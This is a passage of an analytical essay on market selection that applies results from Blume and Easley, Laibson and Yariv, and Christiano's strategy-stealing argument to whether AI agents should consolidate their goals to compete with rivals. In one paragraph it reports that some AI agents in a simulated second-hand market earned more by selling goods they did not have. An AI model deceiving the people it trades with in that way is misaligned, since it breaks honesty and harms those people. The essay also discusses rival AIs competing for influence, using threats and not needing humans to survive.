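### When the wrong traders win

The result can reverse when markets are incomplete. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two traders save by buying the same asset. One correctly believes that it doubles their money each period, while the other, an optimist, believes that it triples their money and therefore saves more. No security lets the accurate trader bet against the optimist, and after ten periods the accurate trader's share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50% to under 2%.

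Maximizing can be dangerous. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly bet any part of their wealth on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and a winning bet doubles the stake. To maximize expected wealth, the gambler should bet everything each time, which leaves only a 0.6% chance of having any money after ten flips. A gambler who bets 20% each time grows richer by about 2% per flip in the long run. Both policies can be consistent, since betting everything suits an agent that values each extra dollar equally and betting 20% suits one that values wealth logarithmically.

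Blume and Easley found that when traders follow fixed rules for saving and investing, the rule with the fastest expected growth in its share of wealth wins, whether or not it comes from consistent preferences. Some rational traders lose to irrational ones. Similarly, in a 1999 model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, firms that maximize their expected discounted dividends are almost certain to fail eventually, while firms with other policies have some chance of lasting forever. If new firms try enough different policies, nearly all the surviving old firms will be ones that didn't maximize profits.

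An agent that consolidates around a goal with no diminishing returns could make itself less likely to survive, because it would accept any gamble that raised the expected amount of what it wants, even one that would probably ruin it.

De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued in 1991 that overconfident investors can survive too. These investors underestimate risk, so they take more of it and earn higher returns on average. Most eventually do badly, but De Long and his coauthors argued that a lucky few grow rich fast enough to increase the group's total share of wealth. Blume and Easley reply that this works only with infinitely many investors. In a finite group every investor eventually does badly, and in their simplified version of the model the group's share falls toward zero. They also object that the original model fixes prices from outside, so rational investors can't profit from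 the others' mistakes.

*Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) gives more general conditions for two traders who differ only in their beliefs. The less accurate trader loses out if either the economy's resources or relative risk aversion is bounded. Relative risk aversion measures how much someone dislikes gambling with a given fraction of what they have. It is always γ in the formula *r*^(1−γ), so the result covers two traders with values like that. If both resources and risk aversion can grow without limit, an inaccurate trader can keep a large share forever.

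A trader can also keep affecting prices after their share of wealth has shrunk to almost nothing. Kogan and colleagues show that this effect depends on how much the share fluctuates, not on its size. An agent's share of resources is therefore an imperfect measure of its influence.

### Markets that protect inconsistent people

The selection argument assumes that inconsistent agents lose resources, but competition between exploiters can prevent this. In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) studied people whose plans change over time and who may not foresee the changes. They proved that in a competitive market, none of these people make a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with, although a monopolist could trick some of them into such trades.

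In the lecture *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) illustrates this with someone who has 3 units of food for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. Each day, this person gives later days half as much weight as the present day, but wrongly expects to weigh tomorrow and the day after equally once tomorrow comes.

| | One trader with no competitors | Competing traders |
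|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After today's trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After tomorrow's trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

Today, the person wants equal amounts of food for the last two days and trades to get them. Tomorrow, they want more food immediately and trade back. A single trader can charge for both trades, leaving the person with less food on every day. If traders compete, each has to offer a fair price, and the person ends up back where they started.

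Competition doesn't prevent every bad outcome, because an agent can end up worse off by its own standards without losing resources to its rivals. Laibson also considers someone who starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units of food for three days, makes similar trades at fair prices, and ends up with 3, 2 and 1. This is worse for the person's self on each of the three days, even the first, because that self cares about having food later. But the total is still 6 units, so no trader has gained at this person's expense.

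Trading in real markets also has costs. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that, with these costs, money pumps are plausible only if people misjudge their own future behavior. An agent that knows it will change its mind is much less vulnerable to them.

Most people can't predict their own behavior this well. *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, by Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, describes borrowers who underestimate how tempted they will be to delay repayment. Lenders offer them cheap loans with large penalties for paying late. The borrowers plan to pay early but pay late, and they borrow too much because they expect the loan to cost less than it does. This happens even if they underestimate the temptation only slightly. Borrowers who predict their own behavior correctly can choose a contract that holds them to their plan.

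In this model, competition forces lenders to return the extra money through better initial terms, so they make no profit from the mistake. But Heidhues and colleagues point out that lenders can't always do this, because overly generous initial terms attract people who don't want a loan and sign up just to collect the benefits. When lenders can't return all the money, they keep some of the penalties as profit, and inconsistent borrowers lose resources to them.

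### Boards and democracies

Company boards can vote in circles and still persist, and Bales extends this point to democracies. One government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X. Countries compete for wealth and military power, yet many democracies have survived.

This is reasonable evidence against a large ε, but weak evidence against a small one. If a country lost 1% a year to changes of policy, its share would fall from 50% to 38% in half a century, and historians could easily attribute the decline to something else. Democracies also compete against countries that are themselves inconsistent, because dictators change their minds and die, and their successors may want different things. Company boards survive for a similar reason, since a board that votes in circles loses no ground to competitors whose boards do the same.

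Selection between AI systems could be much faster, because a developer can replace a model within months, without waiting for it to run out of money. Bales expects developers to keep and improve the most capable systems and abandon the rest, which should make AI less exploitable than it would otherwise be. But developers choose models for their usefulness, so they would probably abandon one that kept losing its users' money, while one with circular preferences about pizza toppings could last as long as any other.

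### Sharing the resources or fighting over them

How dangerous it is for the agent to fall behind depends on what happens to the weaker side. Suppose the agent has five equal goals and a γ of 0.5, and faces one equally strong rival that wastes nothing.

If the two eventually divide a fixed amount of resources in proportion to their strength, an agent that consolidates at the start gets 50% and spends it on one goal. An inconsistent agent gets less but divides it among five goals. With square-root returns, five goals make each unit of resources go five times as far, so the inconsistent agent does better until its share falls to 10%. At an ε of 1%, that takes

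*T* = ln 9 / 0.01 ≈ 220 years

This is longer than the 161 years in the simple break-even model. After 161 years the agent has lost 80% of its resources, but the pair's combined resources have shrunk too, so the agent's share is still about 17%. If the rival captures everything the agent loses, the total doesn't shrink, and the agent's share falls to 10% after 161 years.

A repair does better than either option for a long time. With the repair described earlier, which uses up 10% of the agent's resources and loses another 5% of the value, the agent's share falls to 47% and stays there. The agent keeps about 92% of what it would get from an even split among all five goals, compared with 45% if it consolidated.

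Now suppose the stronger side takes everything, as in a patent race or a war of conquest. Any lasting disadvantage then leads to total defeat. An agent that loses 0.1% a year will be slightly weaker than its rival when the contest comes, and all five of its goals will get nothing. It should switch to a single goal at once, because that gives it an even chance of winning instead of none. But if a repair that keeps all five goals would let it compete equally well, the repair is better, because the chance of winning is the same and victory is worth √5, or about 2.2, times as much with five goals as with one.

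Most contests also involve luck. We can model this by giving a side with strength *x* the following chance of beating a side with strength *y*:

*x*^*m* / (*x*^*m* + *y*^*m*)

The higher *m* is, the more a small advantage matters. If the agent consolidates, it has a 50% chance of winning everything for one goal. Winning for five goals is worth 2.2 times as much, so the agent does better by staying inconsistent as long as its chance of winning that way is above about 22%.

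| *m* | Years until consolidating at the start would have been better (ε = 1%) | Chance of winning after a repair that used up 10% of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124 | 47% |
| 10 | 12 | 26% |
| 100 | 1.2 | 0.003% |

Even with an *m* of 10, this repair is slightly better than consolidating. With an *m* of 100, it is useless unless the agent can recover the lost 10% before the contest. Competition comes closest to forcing the agent to consolidate when small differences decide the outcome, the contest is near, and the agent has no repair that involves only a small loss.

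The two sides may also prefer to divide the resources rather than fight. Suppose the agent has a 22% chance of winning. With square-root returns, a guaranteed 22% of the resources is worth 47% as much to it as the whole, while fighting is worth only 22% as much on average. A rival with square-root returns also gains from this split, since 78% of the resources is worth 88% as much to it as the whole, compared with 78% for fighting. If both sides can enforce the agreement, each gets a share proportional to its chance of winning, and the agent has much less reason to consolidate. A rival whose goal has no diminishing returns would gain only by avoiding the losses from fighting, so it might demand a better deal.

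### Can a single-minded rival grow faster?

A repaired agent no longer loses resources to inconsistency, but it still wants five things. A rival that wants only one might grow faster because it has no other goals to distract it.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to doubt this in 2019, when considering whether AIs with alien goals would outcompete AIs that help humans. His argument resembles a proof about games like tic-tac-toe, in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that something similar holds for influence over the future. Money, knowledge and computing power are useful for almost any goal, so one agent can copy whatever plan another uses to acquire them.

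Suppose a rival that wants only stamps spends a century building factories instead of buying stamps, because the factories will let it buy far more stamps later. An agent with five goals, including art and science, can spend the century building the same factories and then divide the proceeds among its goals. It grows exactly as fast as the stamp collector. If this works, a consistent agent gains no competitive advantage by consolidating.

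But the copying can fail, and one reason is impatience. If the agent spends 2% of its wealth each year on paintings while its rival reinvests everything, its share of their combined wealth falls from 50% to 12% in a century. This is the effect of β in the survival index, and it has little to do with the number of goals. A collector whose only goal is to buy stamps every year falls behind in the same way, while a sufficiently patient agent with five goals does not.

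An agent can't postpone acting on some values. If it wants people to live good lives, for example, it can't let everyone starve for a century and make up for it afterward. The forum comment *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* mentions a related problem: under some values, humans have to survive so they can work out what the resources should eventually go toward. A rival that doesn't need anyone to survive doesn't have to spend resources keeping people alive.

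The comment also argues that simple goals can make influence easier to gain. AIs and institutions that pursue a goal are easier to build if people can check whether they are achieving it, and many people can coordinate more easily around a simple goal. A company that cares only about revenue can tell within months whether a manager is doing well. A foundation that cares about beauty, knowledge and welfare may never be sure, so it can delegate less. The foundation could tell its investment managers to pursue only returns, then decide for itself how to spend the money, but it would have to make sure the managers eventually handed the money over.

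Threats are another problem. According to the comment, one version of the strategy-stealing argument requires a zero-sum game, in which one side's loss is always the other side's gain. The real world isn't zero-sum, since a rival can threaten to destroy things the agent values. An agent that cares about a city can lose resources to someone who threatens to burn it down, and can't make the same threat against a rival that cares only about stamps. A firm policy of never giving in might discourage such threats, but the agent would still suffer if a rival carried one out.

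An agent may also refuse to copy a strategy. In the simulated second-hand market, some AI agents earned more by selling things they didn't have, which an agent that values honesty would have to refuse to do. A consistent agent with several goals but no rule against dishonesty could cheat as readily as a stamp collector, so the honest agent's disadvantage comes from what it values, not how many things it values. Copying also requires the agent to understand its rival's strategy, which may be difficult if the rival is much more intelligent.

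Nobody has measured how large these disadvantages are, but we can use the proportional model to estimate how much they would matter. If a single-minded rival grows 1% a year faster than a consistent agent with five goals, consolidating would leave the agent better off only after about 220 years, or about 2,200 years if the difference is 0.1%.

The difference may also shrink as the agent grows. Suppose the agent has to spend $1 million a year on things that can't wait. That is 1% of its resources if it has $100 million, but only 0.01% if it has $10 billion. An agent whose urgent goals are easy to satisfy can therefore keep them with almost no competitive disadvantage once it is rich, provided it survives the years when it is small. The disadvantage doesn't shrink for an agent whose urgent goals always require the same fraction of its wealth.
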